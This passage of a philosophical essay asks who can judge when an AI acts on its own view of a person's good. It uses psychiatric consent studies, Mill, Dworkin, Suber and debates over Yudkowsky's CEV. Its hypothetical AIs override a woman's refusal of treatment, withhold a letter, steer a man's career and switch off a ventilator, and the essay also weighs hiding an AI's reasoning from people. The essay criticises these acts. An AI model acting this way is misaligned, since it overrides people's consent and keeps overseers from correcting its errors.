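A good act can also fail this test. A child who is glad she learned the violin might have been just as glad to have learned to paint instead, but that doesn't make it wrong to have taught her the violin. Howard accepts that her own rule doesn't settle what to do when a person would reasonably be glad either way, as she thinks the deaf baby would be, so the parents have to decide on other grounds. The rule also doesn't settle cases where someone would regret both options. Her example is Milo, the bored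 boy in *The Phantom Tollbooth*, who wants to be out of school when he is in it and in school when he is out.

The comparison also requires predicting a life that nobody will live, and if the AI makes the prediction, its model of Ruth may be wrong about that life too. The builders could partly check the prediction by asking people who refused the treatment, and whom the AI left alone, whether they now wish they had accepted. But people who refuse may differ from people who accept in ways that affect the answer. To remove that difference, researchers would have to treat some refusers at random, which is what Ruth objected to.

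### What patients say after involuntary admission

Doctors sometimes admit psychiatric patients to hospital against their will, and researchers later ask those patients whether it was right. In a study across 11 European countries, researchers interviewed 2,326 such patients within a week of admission, 1,809 after one month and 1,613 after three months. After one month, between 39 and 71 per cent, depending on the country, thought the admission had been right. After three months, the range was 46 to 86 per cent.

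Some patients probably came to approve over time, but dropout could also have raised the share approving. If half of the 1,809 patients approved after one month, and all 196 who dropped out by the third month were among those who disapproved, the share approving would rise from 50 to 56 per cent without anyone changing their mind.

*Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* covers 10 European countries. After three months, researchers reached 1,353 patients, two thirds of the total, and 847 of them (62.6 per cent) approved of their admission. Depending on the views of the patients they missed, approval across the whole group could be anywhere from about 42 to 75 per cent. Some of these patients may also have taken part in the 11-country study, so the two results may not be independent.

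An English study lost more people. According to *Coercion and Treatment Satisfaction Among Involuntary Patients*, 1,570 patients were eligible and 778 agreed to take part. Researchers reached 546 after one month, 473 after three months and 396 after a year. *Psychiatric patients' attitudes towards being hospitalized*, a Norwegian study that reviews the English results, reports that 40 per cent felt after a year that their admission had been justified. That is about 158 people, or 10 per cent of everyone eligible. Another 15 per cent were interviewed after a year but did not give that answer, and nobody knows what the other 75 per cent thought by then.

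These figures refute the claim that nearly everyone is grateful in the end. An AI that predicted approval for every patient in the 10-country study would have been wrong about more than a third of those who answered. A review cited in *Coercion in psychiatric care* found that between 33 and 81 per cent of patients later saw their admission as justified or their treatment as beneficial. The range is wide partly because researchers worded the question differently and waited different lengths of time to ask it.

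Patients who later agree that their admission was right don't necessarily consent to it, or even feel grateful for it. In *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users*, a South African study, two thirds of patients at discharge recognised that they had needed to be in hospital, but only a little over a third were pleased about it. Many participants in *Severe and Enduring Eating Disorders* acknowledged that treatment had been necessary but described it negatively overall. *Coercion in psychiatric care* reports a study in which 51 per cent of committed patients and 38 per cent of voluntary patients said that they had been violated as a person during their care.

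Interviews show differences in patients' views that a single percentage cannot. *Impact of Psychiatric Hospitalization on Trust, Disclosure and Working Alliance* describes research by Sibitz and colleagues, who found that some patients saw their admission as a necessary emergency brake, others as an unnecessary overreaction, and others as a practice in need of improvement. Someone in the last group might say the admission was right and still have a serious complaint about how staff carried it out. How staff treat patients seems to matter. In the 10-country study, 57.7 per cent of patients whom staff had medicated by force approved of their admission, compared with 64.6 per cent of the others.

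The figures can't show why patients approved. Treatment may have restored the judgement of someone who refused while psychotic, which would make the later view the better one. A patient may also have accepted what she couldn't change, or have been reluctant to criticise the hospital, especially if she was one of the 152 patients in the 10-country study who were still in hospital. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know what similar patients say when they aren't admitted. Even then, the results would apply poorly to Ruth, who was not ill when she refused.

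Approval also does not measure benefit, since patients may approve of an admission that did little for them or resent one that saved their lives. In *Predictors of clinical and social outcomes following involuntary hospital admission*, Priebe, Katsakou and colleagues (2011) found that patients made only limited health and social gains on average in the year after admission.

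## Whether only the affected person can judge the result

Ruth's old friends think the treatment has spoiled her. Ruth says she is content and that it is her life. The AI's builders might argue that her answer settles the matter, because only the affected person can judge the result. A man who hates what the AI did to him could make the same argument against neighbours who think it did him good.

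People who use the slogan may mean any of four things:

- *She knows best.* Ruth knows more than anyone else about how her life is going.
- *Her verdict makes it so.* If she judges that her life is going well, then it is, and she can't be mistaken.
- *She has the last word.* Even if she is mistaken, nobody may overrule her about her own life.
- *Her word is the best evidence.* She may be mistaken, but nothing else tells us more.

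Someone can accept some of these claims and reject others. A patient makes the final decision about an operation even if her surgeon knows far better how it will turn out. A witness can give the best available evidence about an accident and still be wrong.

### What Mill defended

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill made the classic case for giving people the final say about their own good. A person's own good, he wrote, is "not a sufficient warrant" for forcing him to do anything. Others may advise him, and even press their advice on him, but "he himself is the final judge". Mill accepted that people sometimes choose badly, but he thought the mistakes they make against advice do far less harm than letting others constrain them for their supposed good.

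Mill was writing about who may decide, not who may assess the result. He expected people to think a man a fool for wrecking his own life, and wished they would warn him more freely that they thought so. So his argument supports respecting Ruth's refusal before the treatment, but her friends can still say afterwards that the AI harmed her.

Mill also thought that the most ordinary person has far better means of knowing his own feelings and circumstances than anyone else. Society interferes on the basis of general presumptions, which may be false, and which people who see a case only from outside are likely to misapply. Other people also care much less about a man's well-being than he does. Mill's strongest argument against public interference in purely personal conduct was that the public probably interferes wrongly.

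These are good reasons to distrust neighbours and parliaments, but none of them might apply to an AI with a detailed model of Ruth's mind and no aim except her good. To refute the claim that she knows best, the AI's builders would need a record of forecasts about people's lives that were more accurate than the people's own. Nobody has such a record for permanent changes of character. If somebody produced one, anyone who still thought Ruth should have the last word would have to appeal to her authority over her own life instead of the AI's likely mistakes. Refuting that position would take a case in which it is clearly right to overrule a competent, informed adult about something that affects only her.

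Ruth knows better than anyone how a calm Tuesday feels, but she hasn't lived the five years she would have had without treatment. An outsider with records of similar people who turned the treatment down might know more about those years than she can.

*Subjectivists* about well-being claim that her verdict makes it so, since they hold that what is good for a person depends on her own attitudes. In the simplest version, a person's life goes well if she is satisfied with it. In the 1990s, the philosopher L. W. Sumner defended a more careful version, in which her satisfaction counts only if she is informed about her life and her standards are her own. One case of a sincerely satisfied person whose life is going badly would refute the simple version.

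Someone who rejects subjectivism can still treat a person's word as the best evidence. Mill came close to this when he wrote that a man's voluntary choice is evidence that what he chooses is desirable to him, or at least endurable. But Mill also saw that a man who sells himself into slavery can no longer leave, so his staying is no evidence that slavery suits him. Likewise, if Ruth's treatment is permanent, her staying calm is no evidence that calm suits her. If she could take a pill to bring her temper back, without needing anyone's permission, each month she didn't take it would be some evidence that calm suited her. That evidence would be weaker if the treatment had also made her less inclined to take the pill.

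### A contented man who stopped wanting more

Suppose an AI arranges jobs in a coastal town. At twenty, Daniel wants to study whales. The AI wrongly concludes that he would be happier near home, finds him work in the tax office, and never tells him about openings on research ships. Ten years later, Daniel has no wish to go to sea and says he was never really the type.

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster explained how adaptive preferences arise using the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox's desire fades because he can't satisfy it, and he doesn't notice the cause. Elster distinguished this from learning by experience that one dislikes grapes, and from deliberately training oneself to want less, as the Stoics advised. One possible test is to lower the branch. The fox may then find that he wants the grapes after all, while someone who has tasted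 grapes and disliked them will still leave them alone.

The AI could test Daniel by offering him a real place on a ship. If his old wish comes back, that is good evidence that the AI got him wrong and that his contentment made the error hard to see. If he declines, the result is less clear. He may have found that he likes the tax office, or ten years without hope may have ended the wish for good. The test is also demanding, because the AI has to give him back an opportunity it took away, but any correction would have to start with that.

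Drawing partly on the lives of poor women in India, Martha Nussbaum has argued that people can get used to hunger, violence or having no say, and report that they are satisfied. She would therefore judge people's well-being partly by what they are able to do, such as eat properly, move about freely and take part in politics. She wants people to have these opportunities without being forced to use them. An outsider who agrees with her could say that the AI wronged Daniel by closing off the sea, without claiming that he should have sailed.

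A subjectivist could reply that everyone gives up some wishes over time. A woman of fifty who no longer minds that she will never dance in a ballet has adapted, but it would be silly to call her deluded. This is a fair warning to outsiders, because someone who dismisses every report of contentment as adaptation will never learn anything from contented people. The AI likewise learned nothing from Ruth's refusal after attributing it to fear.

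But the reply doesn't save the claim that Daniel's verdict determines whether he was harmed. If it did determine this, an AI could avoid harming people by lowering their hopes before it took things away from them. Daniel still has the final say, since nobody may force him on board.

### A happy life built on a falsehood

Robert Nozick's *experience machine*, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), is a tank in which scientists stimulate your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend. Once inside, you would believe it was all real and judge your life to be excellent. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, not just feel as if they are. If they are right to refuse, a person can be sincerely satisfied with a life that isn't going well.

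People may refuse the machine partly because they are attached to the life they already have. When the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine learning that they were already in one, many said they would stay. The example is weaker as a result but still holds, since others would give up a pleasant life to leave.

Nadia, whose AI withheld a letter from her dying brother, believes a smaller falsehood, and she is at peace because of it. She thinks he never tried to make up with her. If someone asks how her life is going, she may say that it has gone better since he dropped out of it. If someone then shows her the letter, she may say that the AI robbed her. Both verdicts are hers, but on Sumner's version of subjectivism only the informed one counts, which is a sensible answer.

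However, this repair changes who can judge. Until Nadia sees the letter, she hasn't given the verdict that counts, so somebody else has to extrapolate what she would say if she were better informed. A subjectivist who wants to exclude ignorant verdicts therefore can't also exclude outsiders, and may even be letting an AI decide.

Someone might also choose to live with a falsehood. In a mailing-list exchange in February 2000, Yudkowsky considered a person living as Buffy, the heroine of a television series, whose feelings would depend on believing that her home town of Sunnydale was real. He imagined a mind that protected this inner life while an outer self stayed aware of the truth, and called this "overlay informed consent". If the outer self could also stop the simulation, there would always be someone who knew the facts, shared the experience and could complain. Nadia has no such outer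 self. The AI knows about the letter, but its own conduct is in question.

### Margo's directive

Daniel and Nadia might change their verdicts if they learned the facts or got back an opportunity. Dementia raises a different difficulty, because the person may be unable to regain her earlier point of view.

Andrew Firlik, a medical student, described a woman with dementia called Margo. She read her mystery novel in no apparent order and couldn't seem to remember names, but she was one of the happiest people he had met. *Advance directives in dementia care* (Shelton and Geppert, 2024) retells the case with Margo happily looking at the same magazines for hours. Ronald Dworkin asked readers to suppose that Margo, while still competent, had signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. In this scenario, she now has pneumonia, and antibiotics would save her.

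Dworkin thought that Margo's carers should follow the directive. He distinguished *experiential interests*, which concern how life feels, from *critical interests*, which concern whether one's life goes as one believes it should. Margo's pleasure in her magazines is an experiential interest, while her wish not to end her life in dementia was a critical one. *Interpreting and Improving Advance Directives* explains that Dworkin generally ranked critical interests higher.

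Rebecca Dresser objected that the directive no longer applies to Margo because she is now a "new person", a phrase quoted in *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives*. Vogelstein's *Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* sets out an objection that doesn't require the earlier Margo to be gone, only that she has lost the desires and values on which she based the directive. And a doctor can affect only Margo's present and future, so one may ask how her former wishes can bear on the choice.

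According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, Dworkin gave the earlier self authority only after the later one had lost the general capacity to act from her own convictions or sense of self. Being unable to follow a complicated medical decision isn't enough. Agnieszka Jaworska set a different threshold, pointing out that holding values and acting on them are separate abilities, which Alzheimer's disease can destroy at different times. A patient may still care about her family, or about helping people, but be too confused to work out how to act on it. On Jaworska's view, the patient's present values still count, and part of her carers' job is to help her act on them.

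The dispute is hard to settle because each side can explain the other's evidence. If Margo laughs when a nurse comes in, Dresser can say that her life is worth continuing, and Dworkin can reply that Margo expected such moments when she was competent and refused treatment anyway. All four claims also become unclear. "Margo knows best" could refer to the woman who understood dementia from the outside or to the one living with it. "Margo has the last word" could refer to the last thing she said while competent or to what she says now.

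Calm Ruth is an easier case than Margo because she acts on her convictions, looks after her children and can discuss the treatment intelligently, which puts her well above both Dworkin's threshold and Jaworska's. Even on Dworkin's view, the earlier Ruth's refusal gives nobody authority to restore her temper while calm Ruth objects. The AI still wronged Ruth, because her refusal was in force when it acted.

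On another view, the authority of earlier wishes depends on how closely the later person is connected to the earlier one by memory, character and concern. Jeff McMahan held that such connections are important and also supported directives like Margo's, but *Personal Identity and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* argues that he can't consistently do both. If the patient with dementia is only weakly connected to the person who signed the directive, it has only weak authority over her.

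That may be right about dementia, which nobody chose, but applied to an AI, the view would excuse the worst errors. Ruth's earlier refusal would count against an AI that altered her slightly, but not against one that changed her beyond recognition. Anyone who accepts the view should therefore add that changing someone beyond recognition is a grave harm to the earlier person, close to killing her.

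### A person who can't answer

Suppose an AI running a hospital ward switches off Tom's ventilator and he dies. Tom can't judge the result, so if only his judgement can make it good or bad, it is neither. That seems absurd, and a subjectivist will want to avoid it by counting a letter in which Tom said he would want to live in any condition. But Tom wrote the letter before the AI acted, so his sister has to apply it to what happened. Other people can therefore establish that the AI made a mistake, and in Tom's case only they can.

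An AI that learned only from the verdicts of affected people would learn that errors that kill people count against it less than errors that injure them. Suppose it makes decisions for 100 patients. Seventy later say it was right, 10 say it was wrong, and 20 die because of its errors. Of the 80 who can answer, 87.5 per cent approve. If the other 20 had survived with injuries and said it was wrong, approval would have been 70 per cent.

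### Which Ruth is the judge

In Ruth's case, the affected person could be any of three versions of her. The first Ruth refused the treatment, the calm Ruth is glad of it, and an idealised Ruth, who knows more and has thought longer, agreed to it in the AI's simulation.

Letting the earlier and later selves argue doesn't necessarily help. In *Saving Machines From Themselves*, Suber (2002) imagined Hal, a machine that can rewrite its own code and tries out a change on a copy. The original, Hal 1.0, and the changed copy, Hal 1.1, each want to erase the other. Each would force "Hal" to be a version that the other would rather not be. Suber saw a milder form of this whenever people bind their future selves, for example by pouring away all the alcohol in the house.

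An AI that acts on extrapolated wishes judges the result by what the idealised Ruth would decide. Its defender can say that the AI still respects Ruth's last word, and attends to her wishes more carefully than anyone else does, because the idealised Ruth is just Ruth without her ignorance and haste. By this reasoning, she is like Fred, who asks for box A when the diamond he wants is in box B. We say that Fred himself wants box B, not that a better-informed stranger does.

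Someone asked Yudkowsky what happens if a person disagrees with the result. He said it was silly, and even harmful, to argue with your own extrapolated volition, because you would be inventing arguments against a conclusion you would have reached anyway.

The critic replies that this idealised Ruth exists only in the AI's model. If the model is wrong, the actual Ruth is arguing with the AI's mistake rather than with herself, and she can't tell this from inside the argument. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to predict people without simulating them in such detail that the simulation became a person. If the AI succeeds, the idealised Ruth is a set of predictions with nothing at stake, while the actual Ruth has to live with the treatment. If it fails, the idealised Ruth is a second person with her own interests, and her consent doesn't count as Ruth's any more than a twin sister's would.

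Yudkowsky accepted that this restriction might make the AI's predictions about individuals less accurate, and possibly biased. He hoped that the shared wishes of humankind would be easier to predict than any one person's. If so, the extrapolation is least reliable in a case like Ruth's, where the AI uses it to contradict one person about herself.

The defender's case is strong when the idealised person differs little from the real one. Once someone shows Fred that the diamond is in box B, he chooses box B, so the idealised Fred is just Fred a minute later. But when the real person can't follow her idealised self's reasoning, only the AI's procedure connects her to the self whose judgment is treated as hers.

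Courts and hospitals already use a limited form of extrapolation. Under the standard of *substituted judgment*, a surrogate decides for a patient by working out what he would have wanted if he could decide. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the law usually requires the surrogate to follow the patient's written directive if there is one. Otherwise the surrogate infers his decision from his past choices and values, and relies on his general best interests only when there is too little to go on. This process applies only after a patient has lost the ability to decide, whereas the AI would be using substituted judgment on a woman who can still decide and is saying no.

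Isaiah Berlin's warning about freedom applies to this step. *Two Concepts of Liberty* (Berlin, 1958) distinguishes negative freedom, which is roughly the options open to you, from positive freedom, which is being master of your own life. Berlin pointed out that people have used the idea of positive freedom to control and repress individuals. A ruler who claims to speak for your true self can describe forcing you as setting you free. This history shows that whoever gets to describe a person's better-informed self can use it for their own ends, though it doesn't show that no such self exists.

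Yudkowsky saw some of this danger. He said that CEV would have no moral authority, that the extrapolation might be wrong, and that he would have no obligation to change his opinions to match it. But he also guessed that it would hurt people if the system argued with them or even displayed its reasoning, because they should work out their own philosophies. Hiding the reasoning would make errors harder to correct, because Ruth could disagree with the idealised Ruth but never find out whether the simulation was given one argument before the other, or included something false about her.

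### If nobody else can judge

If the slogan is true in its strongest sense, Ruth's verdict is what makes the result good or bad. Then no inspector, court or second AI could establish that the AI had made a mistake about her while she was content. They could find that it had broken its own rules, but not that it had left her worse off. The AI also could never claim to have succeeded with someone who hated what it had done.

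Prior consent would then matter more, since asking Ruth first is the only way to get her judgement before anything has happened to her. But this follows only if her earlier judgement counts. If only her later verdict matters, her refusal is just a prediction of that verdict, and an AI that can shape the verdict has no reason to heed the prediction. Anyone who wants the slogan to protect people has to count their earlier judgement too, at least when the act could change how they judge.

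If only the affected person can judge the result, acts that kill or remake a person would be worse than other irreversible acts. Fred can still say what he has lost if the AI burns his diamond, but if it kills Tom or makes Ruth someone else, it has removed the only judge, and nobody can ever show that the act was right. A builder who accepts this view should therefore be especially strict about such acts.

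The cases of Daniel, Nadia and Tom are good reasons to think that the strongest version is false, but none of them refutes the weaker claim that a person has the last word. Under that claim, other people may conclude that the AI was wrong about Ruth, tell her so, and stop it from treating the next patient. They may not change Ruth back while she objects. So correcting the AI's method requires less than correcting its effect on her, because it needs only good evidence of an error and not her agreement.

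### If other people can judge

Once outsiders can say that Ruth's verdict is mistaken, they have a reason to intervene. Suber defines *paternalism* as limiting people's freedom for their own good, or helping them against their will. The AI was paternalistic when it treated Ruth, and a well-meaning rescuer who restored her temper against her will would be too.

Even Mill allowed a little paternalism in the case of the man about to cross an unsafe bridge. He thought it was right to stop the man because liberty consists in doing what one desires, and the man doesn't desire to fall into the river. Yudkowsky reasoned the same way about Fred's boxes, but Suber notes that Mill doesn't seem to use this reasoning in any of his other examples. Most people with whom Suber discussed the case reasoned instead that the man is risking severe and permanent harm without knowing it, so it is right to stop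 him, tell him, and let him cross if he still wants to.

Both reasons justify grabbing the man, but they differ on when the rescuer must let go. If the rescuer is serving what the man really wants, he may hold on as long as he thinks the man really wants to be safe. If he is making up for the man's ignorance, he must let go once the man understands the danger. Ruth understood the treatment and refused it, so only the first reason could have supported the AI.

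Suber imagines machines that are persons and can edit their own code precisely, but don't yet understand it well enough to foresee the effects. A misplaced bracket could paralyse such a machine, leave it too confused to repair itself, or change what it wants. In what Suber calls *desire surfing*, a machine that wants A rewrites itself to get it, and as a side effect now wants B. It then rewrites itself to get B and ends up wanting C. The machine may end up quite happy with a self it would originally have found abhorrent.

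Suber thinks outsiders have no business stopping the machine if it agreed to each step and harmed nobody else. Plenty of sensible adults have become people their younger selves would have deplored, and they conclude that the young don't know what is worth wanting. He allows that a new desire might not count if it came only from botched surgery. He also insists that the machine must agree before each step, because if someone makes you vile and makes you like it, your later approval doesn't make the change your own choice. By that standard, the AI's treatment of Ruth was an imposition from the start.

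That still leaves the question of what to do about her now. Someone might object to Suber that a machine's mistakes are never permanent, since others can always restore it from a back-up. He replied that this assumes they would be entitled to. He distinguished several cases:

- If the machine agreed beforehand to a restoration, and said clearly enough what would count as a botched change, restoring it carries out its own will.
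- If the change left it incompetent, restoring it resembles sobering up a friend before he gets married or joins the army.
- If it is competent and pleased with its new state, restoring it is as paternalistic as "deprogramming" a Methodist who has become a Muslim, on the ground that the old Methodist would never have agreed.

Suppose the hospital could bring back Ruth's temper without costing her the past five years. She is competent and content, like the convert, but he changed his own mind, whereas the AI changed hers. This difference makes her case harder than any of Suber's. If nobody may restore her, an AI can keep whatever it gains by changing people so thoroughly that they stop minding. But anyone who does restore her will override a competent woman's refusal, acting, as the AI did, on a judgement about what is good for her.

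Offering restoration is gentler than forcing it, but leaves some errors uncorrected. In a hypothetical case, an AI has changed 100 people without permission. All of them are content, but 80 are better off and 20 are worse off. Reviewers can't tell for certain who is worse off, and they pick out 15 of the 20 and, by mistake, 16 of the 80. Forcing restoration on everyone they pick would help 15 people and harm 16. If they only offer it, perhaps 5 of the 15 and 1 of the 16 would accept. Offering is then better than forcing unless the benefit of a needed restoration is more than 1.5 times the harm of a needless one.

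Better reviewers strengthen the case for force. If they wrongly picked out only 4 of the 80, and none of those 4 would have taken up the offer, forcing would be the better choice once a needed restoration did more than 0.4 times as much good as a needless one did harm. So people who think it wrong to force calm Ruth can't rely on the reviewers' mistakes forever. As with Mill's argument against society, they will eventually have to argue that the decision is hers.

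Suber found that the special powers of his machines don't settle the matter either. They have greater freedom to change themselves, which is a reason to leave them alone, but they can also easily destroy themselves, which is a reason to step in. He looked for a tie-breaker in *second-order desires*, which are desires about what to desire, such as an alcoholic's wish to stop wanting drink. Paternalists could stand aside if self-modification always helped these desires to win, but the stronger desire wins, whichever kind it is. A machine whose desire to drink is stronger than its wish to stop wanting drink won't press the button that would cure it, and may even edit out that wish.

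When an AI does the modifying, even that rule no longer holds, because the AI chooses which of a person's desires to strengthen. It could favor the alcoholic's weak wish to be sober, as many of her friends would, or just as easily a passing wish of Ruth's to be more patient. The strength of Ruth's own feelings would have decided the matter if she had been changing herself, but here it doesn't.

Much of this trouble can be avoided before the act. Suber suggests, for example, a "living will" that authorises a restoration. Ruth might write that if she accepts a treatment for her temper and then stops playing the violin for six months, her doctor should reverse it, whatever she says at the time. Such a specific directive leaves little room for interpretation, but on Sun's view, Ruth could still withdraw it after the treatment, since it concerns what others do to her body.

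Suber's other suggestion is a change that ends after a set time unless the person renews it. The month on a low dose is an example. Nobody has to overrule calm Ruth, because the effect ends by itself, and Ruth decides whether to take another dose once her temper is back. She may still be wrong about which life is better for her, and a time limit does nothing about harm she does to other people in the meantime. But she remembers both lives when she decides, and the treatment is no longer affecting her.

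## When one decision affects many people

Ruth can try a month on the low dose because her decision leaves other patients free to make theirs. If an AI offers 1,000 people the same treatment and each has a 1 per cent chance of refusing, about 10 will refuse and the AI can still treat the rest. But a whole town shares a flood barrier, so if the AI needs everyone's consent to build one, a single refusal leaves the whole town without it.

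If each person independently has a 1 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all *n* people accept is 0.99ⁿ. This is about 90 per cent for 10 people, 37 per cent for 100 and 0.004 per cent for 1,000. For an even chance that everyone accepts, each person's chance of refusing would have to fall to about 0.07 per cent with 1,000 people, and to about one in 11.5 billion with 8 billion people.

In practice, people's refusals are correlated. If everyone in the town trusts the same engineer and refuses only when she does, which happens 1 per cent of the time, all 1,000 people accept 99 per cent of the time. An AI that needs unanimous consent therefore has a reason to make people think alike, but their agreement would then no longer be much of a check on it.

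Requiring everyone's consent would stop nearly all harmful proposals. If the barrier would ruin ten farmers, and each has an even chance of noticing in time to refuse, at least one will notice 99.9 per cent of the time. But with 1,000 people deciding independently, somebody will also refuse a harmless barrier 99.996 per cent of the time, so a refusal is almost no evidence that the barrier is harmful.

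Leaving the barrier unbuilt also affects people who haven't consented. Unlike Ruth, who mostly bears the consequences of her refusal herself, a resident who refuses the barrier decides for the whole town, and neighbours who wanted it may lose their homes in the next flood.

### Consent to a system

An AI might get round this by asking people to join a system that then makes the decisions. A participant in the discussion of Loosemore's essay expected this to be the main difficulty with a superintelligence. On this view, the AI is unlikely to force or trick people into things they obviously don't want. It is more likely to design systems that people more or less have to join, so their consent would mean little.

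The participant's example was a system that matches donated organs to patients, using medical data about both. Everyone in the system has probably consented, or at least hasn't opted out. The designers still have to decide how to balance total benefit against fairness, how much of a patient's data to use in predicting the benefit, and when using that data becomes discrimination.

Suppose the system has 100 livers to give out. One rule gives them to the patients who would gain the most years of healthy life. It yields 1,000 healthy years, but only 10 livers go to patients from a poor region, because their other illnesses reduce the years they would gain. Another rule gives that region 30 livers and yields 900 healthy years. Every patient might sign up under either rule, since any chance of a liver is better than none, so we can't tell from their signatures which rule they would want.

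If the AI wrongly concludes that people would choose the first rule on reflection, twenty patients from the poor region miss out on a liver. None of them can identify a particular liver that should have been theirs. Reviewers who find the mistake can change the rule for next year, but they can't take the livers back from the people who received them.

Consent can also fail to protect a community. The same participant mentioned curing deafness. If the parents of every deaf child freely choose a cure, nobody has forced anyone, but the youngest person who is still deaf will grow old with fewer and fewer people to sign with. Giving the deaf community a veto would prevent that loss by keeping some children deaf for the sake of others.

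### Why Yudkowsky started with everyone together

An AI could avoid most collective decisions by following each person's extrapolated volition separately. Yudkowsky thought this might be a reasonable arrangement to end up with, but a bad one to start from. People who start by deciding together can later hand decisions to individuals, but people who start separately can't correct the programmers' mistakes in the rules for how they interact. Yudkowsky called this a "one-way hatch".

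These rules have to settle many questions, including what counts as an individual. Yudkowsky would start with the humans alive today and let their extrapolated wishes decide whether to include chimpanzees in the next version. Programmers who started with individuals would have to get the definition right the first time, because it would be permanent.

A collective procedure can weigh how strong and settled people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. In Yudkowsky's version, a strong and settled preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might cancel a weak and muddled one held by 60 per cent. This gives a minority some protection, but only when it cares more than the majority does.

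Starting with everyone together also makes the result less sensitive to mistakes about particular people. Suppose 800 of 1,000 people would support a rule on reflection, and the AI misreads a random tenth of the supporters and a tenth of the opponents. It counts 720 + 20 = 740 supporters and still gets the right collective answer, but it is wrong about 100 people, and the result doesn't show who they are. Those errors do little harm if the AI is only deciding whether to build the barrier, but a great deal if it then uses the same models to decide whom to treat.

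### Power over themselves

Christian Rovner, whose questions Yudkowsky printed with the essay, worried that a large majority might disenfranchise everyone else, and that the procedure did nothing to rule this out.

Yudkowsky replied that Rovner wanted certain rights to hold regardless of what anyone thought of them. But an AI can learn about such rights only from the people who believe in them, so if most of extrapolated humanity doesn't share the belief, the majority may win. Yudkowsky asked whether Rovner would want a small minority's idea of an inalienable right to have power over him. Rovner answered, "Not over me, but over themselves."

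Yudkowsky said this amounted to building in the individual procedure. Rovner protested that he wasn't imposing libertarianism on anyone, since libertarianism means not imposing your will on others. Yudkowsky told him to go one step further and not impose libertarianism on humankind. He meant that programmers who build in Rovner's rule choose it for everyone, including people who would prefer to live under common rules.

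He conceded that if libertarianism is correct, he is wrong to design a first procedure that allows coercion, and the one-way argument doesn't change that. He had once been a libertarian who ruled out even the smallest effect on a person without their consent. He became unsure because removing all such effects would remove much of human nature, including good parts. His case for the collective procedure therefore rests on his uncertainty about libertarianism. He added that if people had been able to move from an individual procedure to a collective one but not back, he would have favoured starting with individuals.

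For the same reason, he wouldn't write a bill of rights into the first procedure. He guessed that humanity would adopt one, and that people would then say the programmers should never have left those rights to a vote. But if he wrote down ten rights himself, he expected to get at least three wrong. Rovner said he thought he understood, but it still felt uncomfortable.

I think Rovner has the better argument about Ruth, because each person can have power over their own temper without taking that power from anyone else. I think Yudkowsky has the better argument about the flood barrier. Giving each person power over their own life doesn't settle whether to build it, because one person's dry house may depend on someone else's flooded field. Yudkowsky's uncertainty about which effects people may have on each other is a good reason to leave shared rules open to change, but a weaker reason to leave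 open whether a majority may alter one person's character.

### Whether the way back stays open

The one-way argument depends on people still having a say when it is time to hand decisions back to individuals. Yudkowsky described how they might lose it. In his example, only 20 per cent of people care about being nice, even after extrapolation. The other 80 per cent wouldn't vote to hurt themselves, but they might agree that anyone with enough computing power may create innocent beings and torture them, since they would lose nothing by it. They might also rewrite the procedure to leave out the 20 per cent, or make sure that the 20 per cent grew up selfish too. He called this "a real possibility", but refused to prohibit it in advance, because any special provision would add complexity and might forbid something better than he could foresee.

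If the majority did that, the collective procedure would also be irreversible in practice. The remaining voters could in theory hand power back, but the people who most wanted it back would no longer have a vote.

How much this matters depends on the likelihood and size of each mistake. Suppose that, for a member of a minority, a good arrangement is worth 100, living permanently under flawed individual rules is worth 60, and losing all protection from the majority is worth −500. If the individual rules are certain to be flawed, starting with individuals is worth 60. If the collective procedure has a probability *p* of stripping the minority of its protection and otherwise leads to a good arrangement, it is worth 100 − 600*p*, which is better for the minority only if *p* is below about 6.7 per cent. If the individual rules have an even chance of being flawed, starting with individuals is worth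 80, and *p* must be below about 3.3 per cent. Members of a secure majority don't face this risk, so the one-way argument ought to convince them more easily.

People could also move partly from individual to collective decisions by agreeing to common rules, as neighbours do when they form an association. They couldn't bind anyone who declined, and in a large group somebody nearly always would. But if ten people out of 1,000 declined, the other 990 could still live under rules they had chosen together, and only the rules between them and the ten would stay fixed. Programmers could also let a very large majority amend those fixed rules, provided that nobody lost control of their own body or mind. This would protect Ruth and let people correct most mistakes about boundaries, although the programmers would have to define "control" correctly.

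A collective procedure also needs a rule for how much agreement is enough, and people's extrapolated wishes can't supply that rule for the first run. One participant in a forum discussion of CEV warned that if the AI needs too much agreement, a small minority who believe that death is good for people could stop it from preventing anyone's death. If it needs too little, the participant added, 99 per cent of people could agree to kill the other 1 per cent for their own enjoyment and profit. People could change the threshold later, but the first threshold determines which groups are large enough to change it.

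### Bargaining with people who want others harmed

Negotiating before a vote doesn't by itself protect minorities, because a narrow majority could still do whatever it liked to everyone else. Arbital's 2016 article on CEV suggests dealing with disagreements through a version of Bostrom's parliament in which every person has a delegate. The delegates negotiate over what the AI should do, which may include what successor it should build, and then vote. They must bargain *as if* a lottery would settle the vote, so that an option with 1 per cent of the votes would have a 1 per cent chance of winning.

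*A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (Cederborg, 2023) shows that the same rule rewards people for wanting to hurt others. The paper assumes that every delegate represents its person perfectly, so the problem remains even if the AI makes no extrapolation errors.

A reviewer of his post suggested that five people, some cake and a spanking would be enough to illustrate it. Suppose four of the five want cake, which is worth +1 to each of them, and the fifth wants to spank the other four hard, which is worth −10 to each of them. If they reach no deal, they face a lottery with a four in five chance of cake and a one in five chance of the hard spanking. The lottery is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2 to each of the four, so they would accept a mild spanking and no cake, worth −1, if the fifth person promised not to vote for the hard one. He would agree if he prefers giving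 a mild spanking for certain to a one in five chance of giving a hard one. The four would then get a spanking instead of the cake they wanted, even though nobody was bluffing.

If the fifth person wanted something worse, worth −50 to the others, the lottery would be worth −9.2 to them, and they would accept almost any smaller harm to avoid it. The more harm someone sincerely wants to do, the more the others will give up to prevent it.

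In Cederborg's example, a few fanatics believe that everyone else is a heretic who deserves the worst possible punishment. The fanatics' delegates offer to vote for a lesser punishment if the heretics' delegates also vote for it. This lesser punishment can still be almost unimaginably bad, as long as a superintelligence could think of something far worse to threaten.

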